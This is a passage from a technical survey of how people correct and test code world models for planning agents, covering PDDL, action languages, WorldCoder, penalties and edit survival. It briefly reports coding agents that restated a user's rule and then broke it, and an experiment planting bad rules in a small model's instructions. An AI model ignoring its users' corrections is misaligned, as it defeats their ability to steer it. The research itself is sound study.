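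Someone who knows Python can restore the condition directly:

```python
elif action == "unlock" and s["holding"] and near_door:
```

This gives the person full control over the change, but they have to find the right line and know that the program records the key under the name `holding`.

A person who doesn't program can write "You can't unlock the door without the key" and have a language model edit the code. For this rule, the model would probably produce the same line. But the sentence doesn't specify whether any key will work, and the model could damage other rules while editing, as happened with WorldCoder's turning rules.

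An example shows what should happen in one situation:

```python
before = {**start, "agent": (3, 2)}          # at the door, no key in hand
assert transition(before, "unlock")["locked"]   # the door stays locked
```

In WorldCoder, a person could add the full example to the replay buffer. The fit condition would then fail until the language model repaired the rule. Tang and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the repair loop works. The person needs to know only the outcome, so the language model has to guess the reason for it. A special case in which unlocking never works from square (3, 2) would also satisfy the fit condition. A second example, in which the agent stands on the same square with the key and the door opens, would rule that out.

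### Choosing the example

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, measured how much such examples help a language model that plans without a code world model. A symbolic checker, rather than a person, finds the first illegal move in a plan and adds the correct answer for that step to the model's prompt. For example, it may add that only north and south are possible from square (3, 4). With corrections from 60 training problems, the share of plans without an illegal move rose from 40% to 89% on an 8×8 grid. About 2,000 characters of these examples helped more than complete solutions totaling 20,000 characters.

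On a 10×10 maze, Kumar and Cohen also varied the kind of correction. The table gives the percentage of plans without an illegal move:

| Corrections in the prompt | With a map | Without a map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples from random states | 52% | 8% |
| Correct examples from the first failed step | 59% | 32% |
| Notes in words about the first failed step | 63% | 55% |

Examples helped most when they addressed an actual mistake. The notes did at least as well as the examples, but they were added to a different basic prompt, so the comparison isn't exact.

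Wrong examples did limited damage. When the researchers corrupted half of the examples, the share of valid plans in the maze fell from 57% to 36%. A code world model under the fit condition is more sensitive to wrong examples, because a single one can force a false rule into the program.

### Fifty-nine messages for 41 actions

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) gives an early count of corrections made in words. GPT-4 wrote PDDL for one action at a time, given a description of the action and the robot, two examples from another domain, and the predicates it had defined so far. It went through all the actions twice so that it could use predicates from later actions in earlier ones.

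Graduate students with expertise in PDDL then marked the errors. A literal in this table is a predicate or its negation:

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and literals | Errors by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot with one arm | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Changing a tyre | 13 | 108 | 4 |

Three of the 59 errors were syntax errors, which an automatic validator can catch. The other 56 were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. For example, GPT-4's rule for picking up an object did not account for anything stacked on top of it, although a suitable predicate was available. Under its rule for mashing food in a blender, the food ended up both inside and not inside the container.

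The experts corrected the factual errors by writing to GPT-4 in plain English, for instance that "the item is no longer pickupable after being mashed". GPT-4 fixed all 56 after 59 messages. (The total number of errors, factual or not, was also 59.) Of the three extra messages, one repeated a point and two addressed new errors that GPT-4 had introduced while fixing old ones. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors in its own PDDL. It could not fix all of GPT-4's errors either, and sometimes added more.

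Writing one short message per error is little work, but the experts first had to find the errors among 433 parameters and literals, and Guan and colleagues don't report how long that took. The division of labour suited GPT-4, because the experts supplied the facts and it only had to put them into PDDL. The survey *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) concludes that language models fix syntax well but are less reliable at resolving errors of meaning. It also cites evidence that training data for language models contains much of the material in Guan and colleagues' test domains, so GPT-4 might have made more errors in an unfamiliar domain.

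### What the corrected rules could and could not do

Guan and colleagues tried the corrected PDDL on 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks:

| Planner | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with the corrected PDDL used to check its plans | 48% | 33% |
| Classical planner with the corrected PDDL | 95% | 100% |

The classical planner failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the user's instruction into a PDDL goal. Correct rules can't fix a wrong goal, just as a correct transition function can't make up for a wrong reward function. The comparison doesn't include the uncorrected PDDL, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the 59 messages. The researchers also supplied the starting states, so the robot never had to work out where things were.

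Some successful plans were odd. The classical planner occasionally had the robot put a knife on a toaster when it wasn't using the knife. The PDDL allowed this because a knife can physically rest on a toaster, and it contained nothing about where people prefer to keep knives. An expert who checks preconditions and effects for factual errors has no reason to mark the rule that allows this. Someone could add a precondition that keeps knives off appliances, but the planner's next plan might use another strange place. GPT-4 rarely produced such odd placements when it planned by itself, although most of its plans failed.

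### Corrections while the robot works

People can also correct a model as its mistakes come up. In *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a robot proposes an action and a person either approves it or explains why it won't work, for example that a coaster is too large to grasp. GPT-4 uses the explanation to add a precondition that the object must be graspable, and to label this coaster as an example of an object that isn't. It then writes a Python test for "graspable" and revises the test until it agrees with all the labels.

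The person doesn't need to read any rules, but has to stay with the robot while it learns. People gave 17 to 55 pieces of feedback per run, with three runs in each of three simulated kitchen domains. Han and colleagues note that earlier methods needed at least 500 to 1,000 labels for each predicate.

The robot could also reuse the corrected tests. It succeeded in 37% of the hardest evaluation tasks when it learned to set a table from scratch, and in all of them when it started with tests from a simpler domain about storing objects.

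### Forty-two corrections in an action language

Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, had a language model write rules in BC+, an action language. Like PDDL, an action language is declarative: it states what is true of actions and leaves the search for a plan to separate software. Its rules read almost like English. For the door in the running example, they could be:

```
unlock causes locked=false.
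nonexecutable unlock if holding=false.
```

The second line is the missing condition from the Python program. A person could add it without changing the first.

The model o1-preview wrote the rules for 30 puzzles and revised them using feedback from the BC+ software. People then corrected the remaining errors. Seventeen of the puzzles were versions of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In the original, three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The variants change a detail, such as who can row. The other 13 puzzles were river crossings, Towers of Hanoi and Sudoku.

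| | Missionaries and cannibals | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without human corrections | 7 | 8 |
| Solved after human corrections | 10 | 5 |
| Average corrections for those | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Most corrections for one puzzle | 7 | 6 |

Of the 42 corrections, 25 concerned rules, 12 concerned declarations of objects and other symbols, and 5 concerned the question put to the software. The most common problem with rules was a missing rule, which happened 12 times. A missing rule is hard to find by reading because there is no wrong line to see. Some rules were unnecessary. For example, in the version where only one missionary and one cannibal can row, the model added a rule that the two rowers can't share the boat.

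The automatic revision had already reduced the problems from 70 to 42 and raised the number of solved puzzles from 5 to 15. By contrast, 50 rounds of human corrections did not help ChatGPT-4 solve the puzzles directly.

### Asking a coding agent for the change

The language models in these studies are now old. In *World Editing*, Ku, Law and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a harder task, changing the games Minecraft and Terraria on request. Eleven people with experience modifying existing games (modding) wrote 110 requests. Seven coding agents each had up to an hour per request to edit, build and run the game. Tests then checked whether the changed game behaved as requested, and an agent succeeded on a request only if it passed every check.

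The requests fall into four levels: properties (for example, increasing a weapon's damage), objects (adding a monster), dynamics (letting players dash through the air), and whole systems (rebuilding the economy).

| Agent's model | Properties | Objects | Dynamics | Systems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.3% | 86.2% | 81.5% | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.6% | 72.4% | 66.7% | 55.6% | 71.8% |
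| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.6% | 58.6% | 44.4% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 88.9% | 65.5% | 51.9% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.8% | 55.2% | 37.0% | 59.3% | 57.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92.6% | 62.1% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.1% | 24.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% | 31.8% |

Changes to dynamics and systems had more checks to pass, but that doesn't fully explain their lower success rates, because changes to properties still succeeded most often among requests with similar numbers of checks. Each agent tried each request only once, so small differences between agents could be due to chance. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which might do better.

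Adding the missing key condition would count as a change to the dynamics, but it is much simpler than most requests at that level, which averaged about 12 checks. A current coding agent should handle it easily.

Most failed edits still built and loaded but made the game behave wrongly, so a person who requests a change can't assume it worked just because the new code runs. Side effects were rare where the researchers looked for them, with 96.9% to 100% of the checks on unrelated properties passing, depending on the agent. But those checks covered only 30 requests, mostly changes to properties, so they provide little evidence about changes to dynamics or systems.

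An edit to a game changes the game's world, while a correction to a world model has to make the model match a world that stays the same. Ku and colleagues measured whether agents can carry out a request, but not whether the request was right.

### Declarative rules or Python?

Ishay and Lee argue that Python is considerably harder for people to correct than BC+ because it is less constrained and harder to interpret. They did not run a user study to test this. However, they describe three nearly correct Python programs by ChatGPT-4 as easy to fix by hand. The Python programs also had to search for a solution, so anyone correcting them had to read the search code along with the rules. A code world model is separate from its planner, which removes part of that difficulty.

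Declarative notation still has an advantage when one rule applies to many actions. In BC+, a single line can state that the agent is never in a locked doorway:

```
impossible loc(agent)=L & loc(door)=L & locked=true.
```

The Python program has this check in the code for walking. If someone later adds a jump or a teleporter, they have to remember to add the check there too.

Python is more useful than basic PDDL when a rule involves calculation, because basic PDDL has only true-or-false statements. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) includes a robot arm with two joints, where the position of the fingertip depends on both joint angles. A few lines of trigonometry in Python can calculate that position. But Python also allows more kinds of mistakes. In tests with three language models, every earlier type of code world model moved the fingertip directly, as if it were not attached to the arm. A person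 would need to know some geometry to notice and correct this mistake in any notation.

Han and colleagues combine Python and PDDL, as TheoryCoder does. They use Python to test whether an object is graspable and PDDL to state that the robot can pick up only graspable objects. This division seems sensible for human correction, because people can check the short PDDL rules themselves and leave most of the Python to a language model.

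The success of coding agents weakens the case against Python, because people no longer have to write the code themselves. They still have to judge whether an edit is right, and that is probably easier with a short, standalone rule than with a condition inside a long function. No study here gave people the same error in both notations, so we don't know how much easier it is.

### Who did the correcting?

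Only *SimStep* (Kaputa, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) recruited people from outside software and planning research to correct AI-written code. Eleven teachers of science and related subjects used a tool that creates simulations for lessons, such as one of a hot-air balloon, and corrected the simulations without editing the code.

| Study | Who identified the errors or changes | Who edited |
|---|---|---|
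| Guan and colleagues | Graduate students expert in PDDL | GPT-4 |
| Ishay and Lee | Apparently the researchers | Apparently the researchers |
| Han and colleagues | Users, with no details given | GPT-4 |
| Ku and colleagues | Eleven experienced modders | Coding agents |
| Kaputa and colleagues | Eleven teachers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

Lee is also one of the designers of BC+, so the 42 corrections may show what an expert needs rather than what a beginner needs. Han and colleagues describe their method as suitable for non-experts but don't describe the people who gave the feedback. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), which repairs PDDL with automatic feedback, lists user studies with non-experts as future work.

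The study with teachers is the closest to a test with non-programmers, although Kaputa and colleagues report the teachers' classroom experience and not whether they could program. No agent planned with these simulations, and the researchers measured how the teachers experienced the tool, not how many errors they fixed. After a 15-minute demonstration, the teachers rated the tool's usability at 4.66 out of 6 and their workload at 2.64 out of 6. They found the early steps easy but said that correcting errors in the finished simulation took more mental effort. Most described the problem in a chat window, and one teacher "struggled at first with how to describe things".

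The researchers later added a feature that makes this easier. The tool carries out an action in the simulation, such as raising the temperature of the air in the balloon, and the teacher marks whether the result is right. In the key-and-door grid, a similar tool could show the agent unlocking the door with empty hands. The person could then mark the result as wrong without finding the faulty rule or describing the problem. The teachers' ratings predate this feature, so they don't measure how much it helps.

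## Does editing a rule change what the agent does in the way intended?

Most people who correct a rule want the agent to act differently, but a correct rule doesn't guarantee that it will. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people edit a code world model and researchers then score the agent's behaviour. Guan and colleagues scored plans made with human-corrected PDDL, but not plans made with the uncorrected version. The evidence therefore comes from how planners use a program and from experiments on related systems.

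An edit works only if it changes the program's predictions, the changed predictions lead the planner to a different plan, and the new plan is the one the editor wanted. Any of these steps can fail without an error message.

### A penalty that is too small

A smaller grid, without the key and the door, is enough to show how this happens:

```
#########
#A..R..G#
#.#####.#
#.......#
#########
```

The straight route from A to G takes six steps and crosses the red tile R. The detour along the bottom takes ten. Each step costs 1, and the planner looks for the route with the lowest total cost. Someone who wants the agent to keep off the tile could add a penalty to the reward function, written here as a cost:

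```python
def step_cost(state, action, next_state):
    cost = 1
    if next_state["agent"] == next_state["red"]:
        cost += 3                        # the penalty
    return cost
```

| Penalty | Cost over the tile | Cost of the detour | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | Over the tile |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | Over the tile |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | Detour |

With a penalty of 3, the program's predictions change, because stepping on the tile now adds 4 to a route's total instead of 1. The plan stays the same, because the route over the tile still has the lower total, by 1. The planner switches routes once the penalty exceeds 4, the difference in length between the two routes. At exactly 4 the routes tie, and the choice depends on how the planner breaks ties.

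The right penalty also depends on the layout, so a value tuned in one room may not work in another. If the bottom corridor were two squares further down, the detour would take 14 steps, and the agent would cross the tile despite a penalty of 5.

The effect of an edit also depends on the planner. Breadth-first search looks for the fewest steps, so it ignores penalties. For simple environments, Tang and colleagues gave WorldCoder a planner that adds up rewards over a limited number of future steps. With a limit of eight steps, such a planner could not find the ten-step detour, however large the penalty.

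### Edits with no effect and edits with the wrong effect

Suppose the editor instead restores the missing key condition in the unlocking rule. The edit is correct, but this grid has no door, so the planner returns the same six steps. The edit will matter only when the agent reaches a locked door.

A result by Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, makes this precise. Take two versions of a program, $M$ and $M'$, that differ only on a set $E$ of cases. Then

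$$|W(M)-W(M')|\le \mu(E)$$

where $W$ is the average game score, between 0 and 1, of an agent that plans with that version, and $\mu(E)$ is the probability that the planner runs the program on a case in $E$ at least once during a game. The proof gives both agents the same random numbers. Until the planner first reaches a case in $E$, both agents get identical predictions and make identical moves. The published version compares a faulty program with the true game, but the same argument covers a program before and after an edit.

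Editing a rule can't change the agent's behaviour if the planner never reaches that rule. Even when the planner does use the edited rule, the behaviour may not change. For example, with a penalty of 3, the planner uses the edited rule but the agent still crosses the tile.

A wrong name can also leave everything as it was. WorldCoder's states are lists of objects, each with a name in text, so an editor might write:

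```python
for obj in next_state:
    if obj.name == "red tile" and (obj.x, obj.y) == (agent.x, agent.y):
        cost += 5
```

If an edit's condition looks for "red tile" but the object is named `red_tile` in the state data, the condition is never true, so the code runs without an error and no prediction changes. A direct lookup such as `next_state["red tile"]` would stop the program with an error. Checking that every name in an edit occurs in the replay buffer would catch most such mistakes.

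The third kind of failure changes the plan, but to a route that the editor didn't want. Replace three wall squares above the tile with a flower bed F:

```
#########
###FFF###
#A..R..G#
#.#####.#
#.......#
#########
```

The route through the flowers takes eight steps. With a penalty of 5 on the tile, the totals of steps plus penalties are 11 over the tile, 10 for the detour and 8 through the flowers, so the agent tramples the flower bed. The program predicts movement correctly but has no penalty for damaging flowers, which it didn't need when the best route ran over the tile. Adding a penalty of 1 for each flower square raises the total for that route to 11, so the agent takes the detour.

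In the game-modding tests by Ku and colleagues, when a coding agent's change to a simple property failed, the cause was almost always a wrong value or formula, much like the penalty of 3. For larger changes, the most common problem was new content that interacted incorrectly with existing parts of the game, which accounted for 43% of behavioural failures in changes to whole systems. Agents also often got a change nearly right. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 98.0% of the individual checks on changes to dynamics, but passed every check on only 81.5% of those requests.

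### Correcting a belief and inserting a false one

Restoring the key condition makes the program match the world, but people can also steer an agent by making the program less accurate. Adding `or target == s["red"]` to the line that defines `blocked` makes the planner treat the red tile as a wall. In the first grid, the agent then takes the detour immediately, without anyone having to tune a number.

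The false wall causes trouble when the situation changes. In this table, the editor has written the penalty of 5 into the reward function for reaching G:

| Situation | False wall | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach G | Detour | Detour |
| Reach G while something blocks the detour | No route | Over the tile, at a cost of 11 |
| New goal: wipe the red tile clean | No route | Depends on the new reward function |
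| New goal: carry a parcel to G | Detour | Over the tile, unless the new reward function includes the penalty |

The false wall makes some goals impossible, which violates WorldCoder's optimism condition, and the resulting repair might remove the edit. A false wall can also make other predictions wrong. If the rule for walls also applies to balls, the program will predict that a ball rolling towards the tile stops in front of it.

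The penalty keeps the transition function accurate, but it can disappear when the goal changes, because the language model may not copy it into the new reward function. A separate cost function that the planner adds to the reward for every goal would preserve a lasting preference more reliably. This is a design suggestion, and no experiment has compared the three options.

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) describes a system that explicitly separates its transition rules, which state how the world changes, from the logical formula for its goal. A user can replace the rules to plan in a world that works differently, or replace the formula to give the agent another task, as long as the system's set of concepts stays the same. The system recognises those concepts in the first image of an episode and then plans entirely from its rules. It gets no further observations,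 so it can't detect during a plan that a replacement rule is false.

### Code that a planner runs and notes that a language model reads

Many agents keep what they have learned as prose rather than code. This matters for editing because a planner has to use every line of code it runs, whereas a language model can read a corrected sentence and still act as before. Experiments on written notes and instructions show how often this happens, but they don't measure the effect of editing a world model written as code.

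In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of four kinds of agent. The experience consisted of raw records of earlier attempts and short written lessons drawn from such records. Emptying the raw records or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually lowered success a lot, but corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant text or strings of symbols, often made almost no difference.

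One of the agents, ReasoningBank, stored only written lessons. On web tasks it did worse without them, but replacing them with meaningless symbols made little difference. According to Zhao and colleagues, this was because many lessons were too vague to guide a decision, the models gave more weight to the current attempt than to stored advice, and some tasks needed no advice. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer ones may use stored lessons better.

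Even a precise instruction may have no effect, as *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), from October, shows. The experiment planted three bad rules in the instructions of Qwen3-4B, a small language model:

| Planted rule | Accuracy without the rules | Accuracy with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Round arithmetic results to the nearest ten | 80% | 27% |
| Write counts in words | 90% | 0% |
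| Answer navigation questions with "Returns" or "Does not return" | Not followed | Not followed |

With the second rule, the model gave answers such as "five" where the marking scheme required "5". The model also applied this rule to questions about coloured objects, which the rule was not meant to affect. It did not follow the third rule.

A follow-up experiment tested ten candidate rules on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Only the rounding rule lowered accuracy in its category by the required 30 points. Neither model followed rules that contradicted basic facts, such as a rule that a week has six days.

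If an editor wrote a rule that a week has six days, a planner would apply it as written. Code therefore gives the editor more control over the agent but less protection against mistakes. A language model that ignores a false rule like this one may also ignore a true rule that sounds false, such as that the red key opens only blue doors in this building.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested whether coding agents comply with corrections that users gave in earlier work, such as to clean up temporary files before finishing. They built 19 tasks with 29 checks from anonymized records of real use and tested six models:

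| What the agent had | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections found by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in the prompt | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in the prompt | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks during execution | 70.1% |

With all the rules in the prompt, agents still failed to meet 45% of the preferences. Including only the relevant rules did not help, so having too many rules in the prompt was probably not the main problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Adding checks during execution brought the largest gain, but that version also specified when each rule applied, which may explain part of the improvement.

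Zhou and colleagues then tested the full system, TellOnce, which learns such rules from feedback and checks them during later tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol and simulated users, the agent violated 39.2% of preferences on the ClawArena benchmark, compared with 81.5% for the best competing memory system and 100% without memory. Task scores stayed about the same.

A code world model ties an agent's actions more closely to its rules only if the planner chooses those actions. In Schema, the language model decides when to plan, so it could bypass an edited rule by choosing an action without the planner.

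### Comparing plans before and after

An editor can test a change to a code world model without letting the agent act. The simplest test runs the same planner on the old and the new program:

```python
for state, goal in test_cases:
    before = plan(old_program, state, goal)
    after = plan(new_program, state, goal)
    if before != after:
        show(state, goal, before, after)
```

The test cases should include some where the edit ought to change the plan and some where it ought not to. For the red tile, that means other layouts, other goals and a grid without the tile. If the planner makes random choices, the runs before and after the edit need the same random seed, or the plans may differ for unrelated reasons.

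A person still has to judge the new plans. *Language-Guided World Models* (2024) proposes that an agent show its imagined plan to a person for review. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), users watch a revised program run as a mixed-reality simulation and comment on it. That program controls behaviour directly and is not a world model, but the same kind of display could show the agent walking through the flower bed. Checking probably takes most of the effort. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) concludes that when people edit the plans of a group of agents, the main bottleneck is verifying the edits and fitting them into the rest of the plan.

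If the planner keeps choosing the wrong route, the editor can also run the intended route through the program and compare the two totals, as Khan and colleagues did with ready-made plans in their survival game. In the grid, totals of 9 and 10 would mean that the penalty has to rise by more than 1.

Tests can also specify where a plan should fail. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses plans that must reach the goal and plans that must fail at a stated action. For the missing key condition, the nine-action plan that fetches the key must succeed, and the six-action plan that skips it must fail at the fourth action, "unlock". The position matters because an edit that broke walking would also make the six-action plan fail, but at the first action. In the Python program, an impossible action changes nothing, so the test would check that the first three moves work and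 that the door is still locked after the fourth action.

### Checking the edited rule against the world

Comparing plans shows what an edit does, but not whether the new rule is true. Testing that requires comparing the rule's predictions with the real environment, preferably after actions the agent would not normally take.

Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, built such a test for three Atari-style games. Their system saves a state of the real game, then runs the same short sequence of actions in the game and in the agent's model. It compares the resulting events, rewards, lost lives and movements. Some sequences repeat what the agent did, and others replace one or more of its actions. These scores count only things that changed, so a model gets no credit for predicting that walls stay where they are:

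| Game | Observed actions | Alternative actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| King Kong | 0.58 | 0.38 |

The system also uses these tests to decide whether to keep an edit, which a language model proposes. It measures the game score, the accuracy of answers to questions about the game, and prediction accuracy on recorded actions and on the probes. With $\Delta_j$ for the change in measure $j$, the usual condition for keeping an edit is

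$$\Delta_j\ge\tau_j \text{ for at least one } j \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_k\ge-\rho_k \text{ for every } k$$

where $\tau_j$ is the smallest improvement that counts and $\rho_k$ is the largest loss allowed. An edit that makes predictions more accurate can therefore pass before it improves the score. The model needs such a provision because weighted rules, and not a planner, choose its actions, so a better prediction may not affect behaviour at first.

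Shindo and colleagues then changed the games, for example by making the monkeys in Kangaroo faster, and let the system keep editing its model. The system recovered to 86–94% of its original scores, while PPO reached 53–66% with the same amount of further play. The language model could edit both the predictions and the rules for choosing actions, so the result doesn't show what correcting a prediction does by itself.

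These probes require an environment that can return to a saved state. This is easy in a game but usually impossible in a real building, where the editor would have to rely on a separate simulator or cautious trials.

*Agent2World* (2025) argues that validating a newly written world model without running it interactively misses errors in behaviour. To catch these errors, its system has a team of testing agents write unit tests and run simulations.

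### Programs that predict well and still lose

High prediction accuracy can hide a single important error. In July 2026, Aguilar Martín showed this with a chess-like game on a five-by-five board. Under one rule, the player with more pieces wins if neither side has captured the other's general after 100 moves. That rule decides 2.53% of games between random players but about half of games between players that plan ahead.

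A program without the rule can predict every recorded move in a sample of random games. A hand-written program that lacked only this rule was right about more than 98% of the states its planner visited, but an agent that planned with it scored 40.4% against an agent with the complete rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both agents had the complete rules, the score was 49.5%. The comparison used 4,800 games.

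The chance that a random test misses a rule is easy to calculate. If the rule shows up in a fraction $r$ of random games and the test uses $N$ independent games, the probability that none of them contains it is $(1-r)^N$. With $r = 0.0253$ and $N = 40$, that gives $0.9747^{40}\approx 0.36$:

| Random games in the test | Chance of missing the rule |
|---|---|
| 20 | 60% |
| 40 | 36% |
| 80 | 13% |
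| 117 | 5% |
| 180 | 1% |

The expected loss is this chance multiplied by the loss from the missing rule, which was 9.1 percentage points here. With a 40-game test, the expected loss is about 3.3 points.

Programs written by a language model showed the same effect. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 programs from a description that left out the rule, and nine of them passed the test on about 40 random games. In all nine cases, the rule happened to have decided none of the sampled games. Those programs scored 34.5%, lower than the hand-written program, probably because they had other small faults.

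Aguilar Martín then tried to repair the programs with examples. Before repair, the program scored 28%. Given 54 real examples of the missing rule, GPT-5.4 mini produced a program that scored 35% and GPT-5.4 produced one that scored 42%, but neither program contained the rule. With 120 examples, most from constructed positions that could not arise in play, GPT-5.4's program got almost every prediction wrong. When the written description included the rule, GPT-5.4 mini encoded it on the first attempt and the score rose to 53%. Each condition used one program and about 40 games, so the scores are rough.

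This is a reason for someone correcting a world model to state a known rule in words or code and to use examples as tests. Newer models may be better at working out a rule from examples.

Besides running more random tests, developers can test on games played by a planner. Aguilar Martín also designed a small game with hidden information, called Beacon, and a program that inferred the hidden information incorrectly only in rare positions. The program made no errors in 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the agent that used it lost every game. Replacing one of those random games with one played by a reliable planner exposed four errors. Tests of an edited program should likewise include the states the planner reaches with the old version and with the new one, because an edit can lead the agent to states it never visited before.

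### The nearest experiments with people

*Language-Guided World Models* measured how agents performed after language feedback meant to change their world model. However, that model was a neural network rather than code, and the person giving the feedback was hypothetical.

In the study *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026), people typed the corrections, and a system called FLEX used them to edit the robot's reward but not its predictions about the world. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the robot's distance from a laptop, and GPT-4o writes the code that computes these features. After a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for the laptop, widen it to all electronic devices, and remove features that don't matter. The robot then sets the weights from demonstrations and plans a new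 path.

In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, the researchers compared FLEX with simpler ways of editing. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst:

| Method | Feature to add | Add and remove | Add, widen and remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features from a full list | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Rewrites all features in one step | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
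| FLEX | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The unstructured rewrite used the same language model as FLEX, but its results varied much more. Asking a model for the change in one step may therefore be riskier than having it consider each type of edit separately.

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then corrected a simulated robot arm. In each of five rounds, they watched its current movement beside the desired one and typed corrections. The objects on the table changed between rounds. When the researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the desired behaviour by the end of the sequence and kept it. The two other methods, one that could only add features and one that could only remove them, got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Participants rated FLEX significantly better at avoiding unintended consequences than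 the method that only adds features.

The participants worked towards preferences that the researchers had chosen, so the study doesn't show whether people can get the behavior they themselves want. FLEX also uses words only to decide which features matter. If someone types "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", it ignores the request for a larger weight, which only a new demonstration can supply. An editor whose penalty of 3 had failed to move the agent off the red tile would probably type a similar request.

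## Does a human correction survive when the agent goes on learning?

An agent rewrites its program as it learns, so a person's correction can work at first and disappear later. Nobody appears to have followed a human edit to a code world model through further learning. For WorldCoder, PoE-World and Memento 3, one can only infer from the algorithms what would happen to such an edit. The closest experiment, SWE-Touch, concerns agents that repair ordinary software.

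### Four edits to WorldCoder's program

WorldCoder checks the fit and optimism conditions before every action, and its language model rewrites the program if either fails. Neither condition depends on whether a person or the model wrote a given line. The repair prompts published by Tang and colleagues describe the whole program as the language model's own earlier attempt.

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door grid has crossed the red tile, picked up the key and bumped into the locked door, but has never tried to unlock it. Its program matches all the records. The program includes a guess that the agent can unlock the door whenever it stands next to it, with or without the key. It also has a narrow rule that blocks the agent only when it moves right from the square in front of the locked door. A person now makes one of four edits:

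| Edit | Matches the records? | Route to the goal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the red tile as a wall | No, the agent has crossed it | Yes, around the tile | Rewrite |
| Delete the unlocking rule | Yes | No | Rewrite |
| Require the key for unlocking | Yes, no record bears on it | Yes | No rewrite |
| Replace the narrow rule with "a locked door blocks the way" | Yes | Yes | No rewrite |

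These results follow from the algorithm. Tang and colleagues did not test them.

The first edit may never affect an action, because the check runs before the next move. The language model receives the crossing of the tile as a failed example, and the easiest repair is to delete the wall.

The second edit doesn't contradict any record, but it still triggers a rewrite. WorldCoder can't accept a model in which a goal is unreachable, even if the person knows that the key doesn't fit the door. So the language model has to propose a rule that makes G reachable, and the deleted rule is the obvious candidate.

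The third edit passes both checks. After that, the agent normally unlocks the door with the key in hand, and those records fit a program with the key condition and one without it equally well. Suppose a ball appears in a later room and the language model rewrites the program to include balls. If the rewrite drops `s["holding"]`, no record in the buffer shows the loss. The agent would normally relearn the condition by trying the door with empty hands, which is the mistake the edit was meant to prevent. If each rewrite had a 5% chance of dropping the condition (an invented figure), the condition would have about an even chance of surviving 13 rewrites.

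The recorded data support only the fourth edit. If a rewrite loses the rule, the program predicts that the agent will walk through the locked door. The recorded bump contradicts this, so the language model has to repair the program. But the buffer constrains only what the program predicts, not how the rule is written, so the repair could bring back the narrow rule.

Whether an edit survives depends as much on the agent's history as on the edit itself. If the person had walled off the red tile before the agent touched it, the false wall would have passed both checks. The planner would then have led the agent around the tile, away from the evidence against the wall. In their paper on Memento 3, Zhao and colleagues describe how a wrong model can remain uncorrected as long as the plans made with it never expose the error.

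WorldCoder takes 5% of its actions at random, and these would eventually show that the tile is not a wall. On the eleven-action route around the tile, the agent makes at least four decisions on squares next to it. If a random action is equally likely to be any of the six, each of these decisions has a 1 in 120 chance of putting the agent on the tile. That is about 3% per episode, or an even chance within 21 episodes. The first step onto the tile contradicts the wall in the code and triggers a rewrite of the code.

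A penalty in the reward function has the same weakness, because the fit condition covers rewards too. If the agent has crossed the tile and the environment gave a reward of 0, a penalty of 5 is a wrong prediction. In a similar case, shown in one of the printed repair prompts, the language model had subtracted 0.1 for actions that changed nothing, with a comment that this would encourage a faster solution. The environment had given 0, so the prompt presented the penalty as an error to fix. A separate cost function would avoid this problem if it stayed outside the code that WorldCoder checks.

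### When PoE-World keeps a person's expert

PoE-World has neither a fit condition nor an optimism condition. Each time it refits its experts' weights to new observations, it deletes the experts with weights near zero. Piriyakulkij and colleagues choose the weights that maximize the log-probability of the recorded frames minus the sum of the weights' absolute values. An expert therefore gets a nonzero weight only if it raises the log-probability by more than that weight's absolute value.

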